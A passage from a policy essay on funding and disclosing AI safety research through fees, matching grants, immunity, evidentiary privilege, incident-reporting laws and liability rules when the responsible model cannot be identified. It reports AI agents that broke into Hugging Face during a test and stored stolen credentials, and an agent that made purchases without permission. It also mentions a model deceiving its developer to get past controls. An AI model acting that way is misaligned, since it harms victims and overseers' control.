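A developer would still want the survey to produce a low estimate of the danger, because that lowers its fee. Trout suggests making the rewards for honesty very large, or ignoring a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. Under the second option, a developer might exaggerate the danger to raise its rivals' fees. Trout would also have mostly independent experts answer the survey, fine developers heavily for colluding and reward whistleblowers.

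The survey would let developers reveal how worried they are without exposing sensitive details. That helps with security but tells other developers little about the hazards found. A developer that discovered a serious flaw could raise its estimate from 1% to 3%, and its rivals would see a slightly higher average without learning what the flaw was.

The reward for sharing a method would depend on how the government set the fees. Trout recommends making the fee a function of effective compute, though he also refers to individualized fees. If each developer paid for its own system's risk, the inventor in the example would save $40 million whether or not it shared the method. If all five developers paid the same fee, based on their average risk, the inventor would save $8 million by keeping the method secret and $40 million once everyone used it. But under the shared fee, a rival would save only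 $8 million by adopting the method, so it might refuse one that slowed its product down.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends a scheme closer to today's nuclear arrangement, in which ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage, the industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government covers the rest. It argues that the government can get something in return for promising this protection in advance. Access to incident records would be an obvious request.

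### Matching what developers contribute

Trout would use part of the fees to match developers' own spending on safety research. Developers and partner institutions would propose projects, and each developer would contribute to the ones it wanted. The government would then add money according to a formula from Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*. If the contributions are c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ, the project's total funding is:

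F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

If five developers give $4 million each, the square root of each contribution, measured in millions, is 2. The roots add up to 10, and the square of 10 is 100, so the project gets $100 million, of which the government pays $80 million. If one developer gives $20 million, the project gets $20 million and the government adds nothing. The formula provides more when support comes from several parties, on the assumption that the benefits are then widely spread.

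Matching also corrects the incentive to let others pay. When five developers contribute equally under matching, an extra dollar from one of them adds about five dollars to the project. A developer that gets a fifth of the benefit therefore has reason to keep giving until another dollar of research is worth one dollar to the industry, rather than stopping when it is worth five dollars, as it would without matching.

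This result assumes that a little more money always buys a little more research. But the project in the example has a fixed cost of $100 million. If one developer drops out and the other four still give $4 million each, the formula yields only $64 million and the project fails. The four could save it by giving $6.25 million each, and the fifth developer might be counting on them to do so. Buterin and colleagues suggest letting contributors make and withdraw offers during a set period, so that nobody has to commit money to a project that will fall short.

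Matching also works only if developers have a stake in the result. If they bear none of the harm, they will contribute nothing, and the government will have nothing to match. If they can pay only a quarter of the damages, their contributions will reflect only that quarter. Trout's fee deals with this by charging them for the full risk.

### How five companies could cheat

Buterin and colleagues call collusion and fraud the formula's central vulnerabilities. Suppose the five developers each give $4 million to a worthless project and divide the $100 million it receives. Each gets $20 million back, a profit of $16 million.

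Cartels can collapse when a member gains by cheating the others. Under the formula that Buterin and colleagues give for partial matching, a member gains by dropping out only if the sponsor pays less than half of the full match. In their example, the sponsor pays a tenth of the full match, and one of the 100 members gains $801 by secretly stopping its contributions. With five developers and full matching, one that stopped contributing would cut the project's funding to $64 million and its own share to $12.8 million, so it would do better to stay in the cartel.

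The developers could also do this with real projects. Suppose five developers each have a safety project and $20 million to spend. If each funds only its own project, every project gets $20 million. If each instead gives $4 million to all five, every project gets $100 million, and the government pays the other $400 million of the total. One developer could save $16 million by giving $4 million only to its own project, but the other four would notice and could drop it from the next round. An auditor would find five real research projects and might have trouble proving that anyone had cheated.

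Something like this may have happened on Gitcoin, a platform that uses the formula to fund open-source software. In *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements*, Pasquini (2020) studied two funding rounds from late 2020 and found that at least 20% of contributions were reciprocal, meaning that members of two project teams backed each other's projects. Some of these team members may just have liked each other's work. In the main categories, the matching amounts set by the formula also exceeded the available money within four days, in rounds that lasted 16 and 19 days.

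A few frontier developers could arrange such exchanges much more easily than thousands of strangers on the internet. The government could limit the damage by paying only independent institutions, auditing projects and requiring publication, though Trout's outline does not include that last requirement. He acknowledged that both the survey and the matching formula needed more testing. By 2025 he preferred compulsory insurance, partly because insurance is a mature industry and he thought the alternatives were "trying to reinvent the wheel".

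### Money available in 2025 and 2026

Existing funds mostly give ordinary grants. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for about $40 million of technical safety research. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project with £15 million, which had grown to £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. OpenAI's contribution resembles a small voluntary levy, since other developers can use the research it helps fund.

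These funds mainly support academics and non-profit groups, who usually want to publish because their careers depend on it. The funds are therefore a good way to produce shared methods. They are less suited to work that requires full access to an unreleased model, and either fund would struggle to pay for even one project the size of the example.

### Paying for the wrong research

It is often hard to tell whether research makes a system safer or just more capable. RLHF did both, and a company could have claimed a tax credit for it as alignment research. Arbel takes this objection seriously and notes that scores on many safety benchmarks rise as models become more capable. He answers that developers already have every reason to invest in capabilities, so it would be irrational for them to devise elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy. But a developer could claim more of the subsidy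 without diverting anything, by describing more of the research it had already planned as safety work on its tax return.

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would start with broad spending categories that officials can verify, then refine them later. This is a reasonable start, but broad categories make it easier for companies to relabel product work as safety research. Americans for Responsible Innovation's list includes data privacy, fairness and ways for people to work with AI, all of which can help sell a product.

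A subsidy can also pay for real safety research that would have happened anyway. If RLHF was worth more to its early adopters than it cost them, a grant for it would have been a gift. Funders can reduce this waste by choosing research with large benefits for other companies and little commercial value, such as exploratory work on methods that no current product uses. A grant-maker can choose project by project, whereas a tax credit goes to everyone who qualifies.

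Judging quality is difficult under any of these schemes. Narotzki warns that tax authorities may lack the expertise to assess claims about AI safety. Requiring publication lets other researchers check the work, but a company can publish many papers of little value. Trout argues that matched projects would need little vetting, because developers would put their own money into the ones they expected to work. But when each developer risks only $4 million on a $100 million project, it has fairly little reason to choose carefully. Expert panels would probably choose better, though many of the best-informed experts have worked for the companies applying.

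Helping one developer more than its rivals also carries a risk. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen and colleagues, 2023) modelled competing developers who divide their spending between safety and performance. It found that subsidizing a much more safety-conscious developer often makes disaster less likely, but subsidizing one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious can often do harm. The model concerns the price of computing power, which a developer can also use to build stronger systems. A grant restricted to published safety research should be less dangerous, but it could still free up the developer's own money to spend on performance.

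Subsidies work least well for research that finds hazards, because its cost may be only part of what discourages it. In the earlier example, a strictly liable developer's test record would help victims prove their case, so running the test raised the developer's expected costs by $30 million. A grant that covered only the price of the test would not persuade the developer to run it. The funder would have to pay another $30 million to offset the legal risk, or lawmakers would have to reduce that risk.

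## Legal protection and legal duties for disclosure

Lawmakers have tried to address the legal risk of testing and disclosure in two ways. Some have offered developers protection from lawsuits in exchange for disclosure, while others have required disclosure and set fines for developers who don't comply. Either approach can produce many documents, but these add to shared safety knowledge only if they contain enough technical detail and other developers can read them.

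### Immunity for developers that publish

In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, in the U.S. Senate. It would protect a developer from civil liability for errors its AI product makes when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. The professional would stay responsible for the advice.

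To qualify, the developer would have to publish a model card, which describes the product's training data, tests, performance and limitations. It would also have to publish the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, including hidden prompts and the guidance it gives to human raters. It could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. After discovering a serious new type of failure, it would have 30 days to update these documents. If it missed the deadline and the omission caused harm, it would lose its protection. The protection would never cover recklessness or wilful misconduct.

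Rivals could use much of this material, for example by testing for the known failures it lists and copying rater guidance that works. The model card would also have to be at least as rigorous as those of industry peers, so one developer's better evaluation could oblige the others to improve theirs. The bill would reward the kind of openness that the Wan family's lawyers have used against OpenAI. It would not cover that case, because the family claims that ChatGPT advised the patient directly.

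However, a developer that never looks for failures has nothing to disclose and keeps its immunity, while one that finds a serious failure and keeps selling the product may have created evidence of its own recklessness. The bill therefore reduces the legal risk of knowing about failures but gives developers little reason to look for them. It would also make the professional liable instead of the developer. In the model by De Chiara and colleagues, the developer does not pay to improve accuracy when the professional is liable.

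The RISE Act does not cover cyberattacks by an escaped model or help with building a biological weapon, because neither involves a professional serving a client. AIP's tracker page for the bill, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025), lists no cosponsors and no action after its introduction.

### How California's SB 813 lost its shield

The first draft of California's SB 813, in March 2025, offered much broader protection. The state attorney general would have approved private organizations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, certification would have been a defence to any claim except one for intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) that the defence would also have protected companies that bought and used the system, even if they were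 negligent.

Developers would have received this protection partly in exchange for information. Each certifier would have needed a plan for requiring developers to report the risks they detected, their incidents and their efforts to reduce risk. A certifier with several frontier developers as clients could have noticed patterns across them, but the public would have received only aggregated information.

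The protection shrank over the next 18 months. In spring 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which a plaintiff could rebut with contrary evidence. By January 2026 the presumption was not among the provisions listed in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). A later version would have created a state commission to write safety standards, but amendments in August removed both the commission and the standards, according to BSA, a software trade association.

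Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026 with no liability protection left in it. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for recognizing expert auditors, known as independent verification organizations. Developers do not have to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the system was audited is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

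That clause may change very little. When the Consumer Attorneys of California opposed the first draft, they argued that courts could already consider whether a company had followed reasonable standards. The clause also doesn't specify which side an audit helps, so developers have no guarantee that paying for one will improve their position.

The recognized auditors will have to report each year on their standards and methods, but not on their findings about any developer. Rivals might therefore learn better ways to test systems without finding out which ones failed. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, then report the groups' findings to the legislature. These meetings could spread more knowledge than the audits, even though they are about how to choose and assess auditors.

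TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the first draft, even though they represent many companies that would have gained protection. They objected that the criteria were vague and that the certifiers excluded industry. Their opposition is weak evidence about frontier developers in particular, but it suggests that even near-total immunity may not persuade companies to accept outside scrutiny whose terms they don't control.

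### Does immunity make companies careless?

Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee argued that the original shield would leave injured people to bear losses they were not responsible for. In their example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could sue neither the company nor the software's developer.

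The staff also expected a certified developer to do little more than certification required. The legal shield was intended to bring out knowledge, but it would give companies using the developer's product a reason not to examine the danger at all, because if they knew about it, a court might find that they had caused the harm intentionally.

Academics and civil society experts who supported the bill replied that AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies, and that independent experts could set strong safety standards and revise them as the technology developed. Their argument is most persuasive for slow, widespread harms such as chatbot-related depression. Victims could rarely prove such harms in court, so an inspection that finds the problem early may protect them better than a right to sue.

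But this reply depends on the certifier doing its job well. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) warned that certifiers need clients and may compete for them by being lenient. An audit could also become obsolete within weeks or months as capabilities advance. He used the example of Operator, an OpenAI agent that spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, even though OpenAI had built a safeguard to prevent unapproved purchases. If OpenAI could not tell that the safeguard would fail, an outside certifier might not have known either.

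Haykel sorts policies for harm by AI agents into three types. The "stick" is ordinary liability, the "carrot" is immunity in exchange for audits or disclosure, and the "net" is a fund that compensates victims regardless of fault. The American vaccine injury programme, an example of such a fund, has paid over $4 billion since the 1980s. Victims would be paid faster by a fund than through the courts, but there would be less need to investigate what the developer did wrong. Haykel suggests combining the approaches, for instance by giving immunity only to developers that accept audits and take part in a compensation fund.

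He also describes three ways to limit a shield. It could apply only in certain settings, as in the RISE Act; it could cap the damages a certified developer would owe; or it could block claims by customers who chose to use the system while leaving the developer fully liable to bystanders. The last option best addresses the risk externality, because customers can switch to another provider. But it could block claims like the Raine family's, even though a teenager who confides in a chatbot has not negotiated the terms.

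### The five developers with immunity

In the five-developer example, suppose each system starts with a 0.5% chance of the $40 billion accident and every developer could pay in full. Each then expects to pay $200 million in damages. If the government offered a developer complete immunity for carrying out and publishing the $100 million project, the developer would expect to save $100 million overall.

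Immunity is an expensive way to buy research. Even if the developer used the new method, its potential victims would face $160 million of expected harm with no compensation. A $60 million grant would have paid for the same project and let them keep their legal claims. With immunity, the developer also couldn't save on damages by funding another project or adopting a rival's method.

If each developer could pay only $10 billion, immunity would be worth $50 million, and none would do the project in exchange for it. A full shield is therefore most attractive to developers that could have compensated their victims.

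The limited shields have different effects on research. If every developer could pay in full but the law capped damages at $4 billion, the method would save each one only $4 million instead of $40 million. Immunity from customers' claims alone would leave the $40 million unchanged, because the accident harms outsiders.

### Protecting the report instead of the company

Lawmakers can also leave a company liable but prevent anyone from using its safety report against it. Aviation and medicine have both done this.

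In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a hill in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had narrowly missed the same hill about six weeks earlier after a similar misunderstanding about when to descend. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The US government responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send it confidential reports of mistakes and near misses. NASA runs it because crews did not trust the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend their licences. NASA removes identifying details, then publishes reports in a searchable database and sends alerts about urgent hazards.

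The FAA is not allowed to use these reports to punish the people who file them. If it learns of a violation some other way, it will usually waive the penalty for someone who reported the event within ten days, as long as the violation was inadvertent and the person had no other recent violations on record. The FAA can still record the violation. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and it doesn't give airlines immunity from lawsuits.

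Under a federal statute, people suing for damages over an accident cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's report, including its conclusions about cause, as evidence. They may still use the investigators' factual findings.

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 gave hospitals a stronger privilege. A hospital can analyse an error and send the analysis to a patient safety organization, which collects reports from many hospitals and advises them on preventing similar errors. With narrow exceptions, plaintiffs cannot demand the analysis or use it in court. Plaintiffs can still obtain the patient's medical record, and the hospital cannot hide an existing document by sending the organization a copy.

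In 2019 the health department's inspector general reported that 59% of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organization, and that nearly all of those hospitals found it valuable. This is encouraging, but it measures hospitals' opinions rather than patients' injuries. The privilege also restricts who can learn from the analysis. The Act penalizes people who improperly disclose identifiable material, so a lesson may reach other hospitals only through the organization's advice or in anonymized data.

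A similar privilege for AI developers would remove one reason to avoid testing, but they might still not act on the results. In the earlier example, a $30 million safeguard prevented $50 million of expected harm if the system was dangerous, but victims could prove their case only 20% of the time without the developer's test record. If the record were privileged, testing would no longer increase the developer's expected damages. But if the test revealed a danger, the safeguard would save only $10 million in expected damages, so a developer that cared only about money would not buy it.

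The developer would buy the safeguard only if victims had at least a 60% chance of proving their case from other evidence. A privilege therefore works best when plaintiffs can still get the underlying facts, as they can with medical records. For AI, this could mean protecting a developer's analysis of why its model misbehaved while letting plaintiffs see the logs of what the model did. Even if the developer ignored its own finding, a rival might act on it, provided someone was allowed to share it.

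### What developers already have to report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to publish the framework they use to manage catastrophic risks. It also requires every frontier developer to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

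The definition of such an incident is narrow. It covers injuries or deaths caused by stolen model weights or by loss of control of a model, as well as harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is unclear whether the intrusion into Hugging Face would qualify, since it caused no reported injuries and happened during a hacking test.

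The reports can be brief. According to the text published by Counsel Stack, the state's reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The law doesn't require the developer to explain the cause or how it fixed the problem, the details a rival would most want to know.

Rivals will not see the incident reports, because the law exempts them from public records requests. It also exempts the summaries that large developers submit on the risks of using models internally. Officials may pass incident reports to other agencies. From 2027, the Office will produce an annual report of anonymized, aggregated information, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security.

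The exemption applies to requests made to the state, so it does not stop a plaintiff from seeking the developer's own copy in a lawsuit. The plaintiff's lawyer may therefore be able to read a report that other developers' safety teams cannot.

New York's RAISE Act, which is unrelated to the federal RISE bill, takes effect in January 2027. It requires large developers to report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, and to publish information about their safety protocols. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers and issue annual reports. The short deadline helps officials respond to an emergency, but it gives the developer less time to work out why the incident happened.

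SB 315, which the Illinois legislature passed in 2026, largely follows California's law but adds a mandatory annual audit by an independent third party. The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the law and describes any material deviations. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the Illinois attorney general and emergency management agency may see the full report, while the developer publishes a high-level summary. Such audits can help catch a company that breaks its own promises, but they are less useful for judging whether those promises were adequate, and a developer could pass every audit without discovering anything new.

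The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, which helps signatories show that they comply, sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The reports must analyse the root cause, including any safeguards that failed, and describe related patterns such as near misses. Signatories also give the Office a report on each model's risks and the measures taken against them.

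Another developer could learn a lot from such an analysis, but the AI Office must not disclose confidential information. Signatories publish summaries of their risk reports only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. The Office could still use what it learns to warn the industry or improve its guidance.

| Rule | Most useful content | What other developers can see |
|---|---|---|
| Federal RISE bill, not enacted | Test methods, known failures and behavioural instructions | Nearly everything, apart from some trade secrets |
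| California SB 813 | Auditors' methods | Auditors' annual reports, if published, with redactions |
| California SB 53 | Safety frameworks and short incident reports | Frameworks, plus aggregated incident information from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety protocols and rapid incident reports | Protocols and the oversight office's annual reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Safety frameworks and compliance audits | Frameworks and audit summaries |
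| EU code of practice | Root causes of incidents and reports on model risks | Summaries in some cases |

### The gap in federal law

In mid-September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face intrusion, CNA reported that US federal law still did not generally require AI developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour. A company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may not have to tell anyone unless the incident exposes private data, harms consumers or triggers another specific rule. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors. Rivals can read those disclosures, but the disclosures cover the likely effect on the company's business more than the behaviour of its models.

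Congress was considering several proposals. One bill would require companies to report dangerous AI behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, even if it had not yet caused harm. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would require federally licensed organizations to audit large frontier developers twice a year. Unlike the Illinois auditors, these organizations would assess whether a developer's safeguards were adequate as well as whether it had complied. A federal centre would receive the results and publish aggregate findings.

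Anthropic proposed a more open system the same month. Independent evaluators would see a developer's unredacted risk report and its most capable models, then publish a review of whether they disagreed with any of the report's main claims. They could not reveal confidential information, such as details of a model's architecture, but could otherwise publish their concerns. Of all these proposals, this would probably give rivals the most useful outside criticism. But the evaluators would review conclusions the developer had already reached, and might not have the time or money to investigate a danger the developer had never considered.

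### Combining duties with protection

A duty to report helps only if the developer knows about the incident. California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so weak monitoring can postpone the duty indefinitely. The extra damages Ramakrishnan proposes for undisclosed incidents would make nondisclosure more expensive, but mainly when a victim wins in court. A protected reporting system makes reporting safer but doesn't require it.

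Aviation combines legal duties to disclose with legal protection for disclosure. Airlines must report accidents and certain serious incidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, while people who voluntarily report lesser mistakes get protection. A similar system for AI would require developers to disclose serious incidents and dangerous test results, and would protect more detailed analyses and reports of near misses. An independent body could remove sensitive details and send the technical lessons to every developer. Developers would remain liable for the harm itself, so they would still have a reason to fix what they found.

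The law would have to specify how legal protection for disclosures applies to disclosures that are required. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), Florida's Supreme Court held that the patient safety privilege did not cover incident reports that state law already required hospitals to make. Under a similar ruling, an AI developer could lose protection for an analysis by including it in a required report, and might therefore give the government as little detail as possible.

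Removing names would also be much less effective than it is in aviation. A near-miss report could come from any of hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and their models differ in ways that competitors recognize. A description detailed enough to help another developer prevent the same failure may also reveal whose model failed.

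## Who must be identified for each scheme to work

Liability, insurance and public funding differ in who must be identified before money is paid. A lawsuit requires an injured person and a company to sue, while a government can fund research before any accident has happened.

Suppose one developer pays for a method that stops models from helping with bank fraud. A second developer adopts it, but a third doesn't, and criminals use the third developer's model to empty a thousand people's accounts. The third developer helped cause the harm, the account holders suffered it, the first developer paid for the research, and the second benefited from it. The research also benefited the people whom criminals would otherwise have robbed with the second developer's model, but nobody can identify them because they were never robbed.

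| Scheme | Who caused the harm? | Who suffered it? | Who did or paid for the research? | Who benefits from it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual liability | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Shared liability | Yes, before other developers owe anything | Yes | No | No |
| Liability insurance | Yes, before the insurer pays a claim | Yes | No | No |
| Levy | No, only who belongs to the class that pays | No | Only whoever receives the money | No |
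| Grant | No | No | Yes, before the work starts | No |
| Prize | No | No | Yes, after the work succeeds | No |
| Charge on beneficiaries | No | No | Yes, and what it cost | Yes, and roughly how much each one gains |

Friedman's shared liability proposal still requires identifying a responsible developer, because the other developers pay only after a court has found one of them liable. Liability insurance is a little more flexible, since an insurer collects premiums and can fund research before anyone files a claim.

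Potential victims can also insure themselves, and their own insurer will pay even if nobody knows whose model did the damage. This encourages victims to improve their defences, but the developer has no reason to change anything unless the insurer identifies it and sues to recover the money.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Attribution, or establishing which model and which company caused a harm, can be difficult even for a victim with a lot of technical skill. By the time Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, the company had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion. It could reconstruct the timeline and list the credentials the attacker had touched, but it could not identify the model or tell whether it was hosted (run on a provider's servers) or open-weight (available for anyone to download and run privately).

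Other companies' safeguards made the investigation harder. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with hosted frontier models, but the safeguards blocked its requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers. A smaller victim might not have had the computers or staff to do that.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how the two companies traced the Hugging Face breach to OpenAI's models. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems, with no apparent connection to Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging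 Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its own investigation had found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

By then about a week had passed since the attack, which ran from 11 to 13 July according to Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*. Luck also played a part, because the activity that set off OpenAI's alarm was separate from the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI might have taken longer to find out if its agents had not also misbehaved in its own systems. Investigators might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI anyway through the server name in Hugging Face's records, but an attacker that left fewer traces, or a developer that chose to say nothing, could have kept the source hidden.

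After OpenAI's announcement, the main obstacle to a lawsuit was proving that the company had been careless. Weil points out that if a human employee had broken in to cheat on a work exercise, OpenAI would have been liable however carefully it had hired and trained that person, but the law does not treat a model as an employee. Weil reports that bills in Rhode Island and New York would make a developer liable when its model does something that would be a civil wrong if a human did it, unless a user or intermediary intended the conduct or was careless about it. The victim would then not have to prove the developer's fault, but would still have to find out whose model it was.

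*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) suggests making the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it jointly liable for the harm. A victim could then recover full damages after finding only one of them. This would help when a criminal rents access to a model and disappears, because the hosting company can usually be found, but not when the criminal runs an open-weight model at home.

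Hugging Face needed only the name of a company to seek damages. Another developer trying to prevent a similar intrusion would need to know much more about the models and the conditions they worked in. OpenAI's report gives some of this information, including that the test contained impossible tasks and that the agents influenced one another through messages, but a court could have awarded damages without learning either fact.

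### Open weights and missing evidence

Ramakrishnan argues that a developer can benefit from choosing the more dangerous way to release a model, because an openly released model is difficult to trace. A developer that offers access only through its own servers can log what people do with the model. If it publishes the weights instead, criminals can run the model privately and leave no such record.

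Suppose a model could help with a cyberattack that does $1 billion of damage. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, the chance of an attack is 1%, and the victims have an 80% chance of proving that the model was involved. If the developer publishes the weights, the chance of an attack rises to 3%, but the victims' chance of proof falls to 10%. Expected harm rises from $10 million to $30 million, while the damages a strictly liable developer can expect to pay fall from $8 million to $3 million.

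Under negligence, a court might excuse a developer that kept control of its model but hold liable one that published the weights without a good reason. The first would then expect to pay nothing and the second $3 million, so the safer choice would also be cheaper. But if the court considered open release reasonable, the developer would owe nothing either way and would probably choose whichever release was more profitable.

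As in the *Zuchowicz* case, judges may require less proof of causation when a defendant has clearly been careless. In a 1962 case that Ramakrishnan cites, a ship's captain refused to turn back for a crewman who had gone overboard and was last seen more than five hours earlier. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but the court made the shipowner pay full damages. Similar leniency toward victims would make a reckless open release less attractive. In the example, even a strictly liable developer would prefer to keep control of its model if the victims of an open release had more than about a 27% chance of proving their case. Ramakrishnan speculates that judges might demand stronger proof of causation under strict liability, because they would not have carelessness to guide them.

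Open weights also have safety benefits that a rule against untraceable models could remove. Outside researchers can study an open-weight model without asking its developer, and Hugging Face used one to investigate the attack.

### Harm without a traceable cause

Some harms are so diffuse that identifying the model involved would not lead to a lawsuit. After election interference, for example, no voter can show a personal loss for which a court would award damages.

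Weil also thinks liability cannot cover some harms that result from long causal chains. For example, a leading developer might publish details of its model and training that help slower rivals catch up. The leaders might respond by working faster and taking less care, and one of them might then have a serious accident. Everyone may know who published the details, but Weil thinks it would be neither appropriate nor feasible to hold that company responsible for how the others responded to the competition.

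This limit on liability probably helps safety knowledge spread, because developers would publish less if they were liable for every remote effect their papers had on rivals.

### When the injurer is unknown

Courts have sometimes let victims collect damages without identifying the company that injured them. The best-known example is *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a California case about diethylstilbestrol, or DES, a drug that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage. Judith Sindell and Maureen Rogers alleged that their mothers had taken DES while pregnant with them and that the drug had given the daughters cancer years later. They could not establish which company had made their mothers' pills because many companies had sold the drug.

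The court allowed Sindell to sue several manufacturers together. Redemann (1980) explains in *Manufacturers' Liability Based on a Market Share Theory* that the plaintiff has to sue companies that together made a substantial share of the product, and each pays damages in proportion to its share of the market. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that it could not have made the pills in question.

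Market share was a reasonable basis for dividing liability for DES because the companies made it to the same formula. A company that sold a tenth of equally dangerous pills probably caused about a tenth of the injuries, so over many cases it would pay for roughly the harm it had done. AI models differ much more. Suppose two developers each have half the market, but one's model is three times as likely to help with an attack. The safer developer causes a quarter of the harm but pays for half, twice what it should, while the other pays only two-thirds of what it should. Friedman's formula for shared liability has a similar weakness because it depends mostly on size.

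The market would also be hard to define. When Hugging Face did not know whether the model that attacked it was hosted or open-weight, a list of possible defendants would have had to include foreign developers whose models people download for free. Those developers have no sales to count and may have no assets in the country where the victim sues.

In the five-developer example, market-share liability would still pay victims in full for accidents that nobody can trace. If the developers had equal shares, each would pay $8 billion of the $40 billion in damage, which all of them could afford. A single responsible developer could pay only $10 billion. If every accident were untraceable, the safety method would save a developer $8 million for each of the five systems that used it, including its own. The inventor would then have a reason to share the method, though a rival would save only $8 million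 by adopting it.

The rule could also encourage developers to keep better records. A developer with complete logs could show that its model was not involved and avoid paying the $8 billion. If each of the five is equally likely to be responsible, a developer with logs has a four-in-five chance of paying nothing and a one-in-five chance of losing everything it has. Its expected payment after an accident is therefore $2 billion, compared with $8 billion without logs. A developer that had published its weights could not clear itself this way, which would offset some of the advantage that Ramakrishnan describes. But if every innocent developer cleared itself, the victims could collect only from the responsible one, which could pay just a quarter of the damage.

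Few courts followed California at first. *Into the Quagmire*, a law review comment on a later DES case in Washington state, counted only one other court that had applied Sindell's theory to DES. Washington's Supreme Court also rejected the theory, but created a variation in which the plaintiff needed to sue only one manufacturer, which could then bring in others. The comment argued that this version was open to many of the same criticisms.

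Asbestos litigation has mattered much more in practice, according to Ramakrishnan. A worker with cancer might have breathed fibres from a dozen companies' products over 30 years, and no doctor could tell which fibres caused the tumour. Courts therefore greatly relaxed the proof they required. In California, for example, a worker has to show that they were exposed to a company's product and that it contributed substantially to their total dose, and therefore to their risk of cancer. They do not have to show that the company's fibres produced the tumour.

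This approach requires the victim to know which products were involved, though the products need not be identical. It therefore suits chatbots better than cyberattacks. If a teenager confided in two chatbots before harming himself, his accounts would probably show what each had written, and a court could ask how much each contributed. By contrast, Hugging Face did not know in July which models it had been exposed to.

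Legislators can avoid the question of who caused an injury by charging a whole industry. The US Black Lung Disability Trust Fund pays sick coal miners when nobody can identify a responsible mine operator, or when the operator cannot pay. A tax on each ton of coal finances the fund. The government must identify the companies that owe the tax and measure their coal, but it doesn't have to prove which mine made a miner sick. The tax gives an operator little reason to reduce the dust in its mine, because the rate doesn't depend on dust levels. A levy on AI developers would have the same drawback unless it varied with risk, but it could still pay for research.

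### Charging the people who benefit

Liability makes companies pay for harm they do to others. In principle, the law could also let companies collect payment from those they benefit. *Negative liability* (2009), a paper in the Journal of Legal Studies, observes that the two problems are symmetrical, but that legal systems have no general rule requiring people to pay when they gain from someone else's work.

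*Private Production of Public Goods* (Porat, 2009) proposes letting people who produce a benefit for others charge them for it without their prior agreement. In Porat's example, a landowner can construct a building for 15 that would be worth 10 to him and 10 to his neighbours combined. He will not construct it unless the neighbours contribute at least 5, and each of them would prefer to let the others pay. Under the proposed rule, he could build and then charge them half the cost, 7.5. He would gain 2.5, and the neighbours together would gain the same amount.

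Existing law allows such charges only in narrow cases. A doctor who treats an unconscious stranger can bill the patient, and an heir whose lawsuit enlarges an estate can sometimes recover part of the legal costs from the other heirs. Outside emergencies, courts usually require an existing connection between the parties, and they favour people who preserved something over people who created something new. Porat would drop both restrictions, so his rule could in principle cover a new safety method that benefits strangers.

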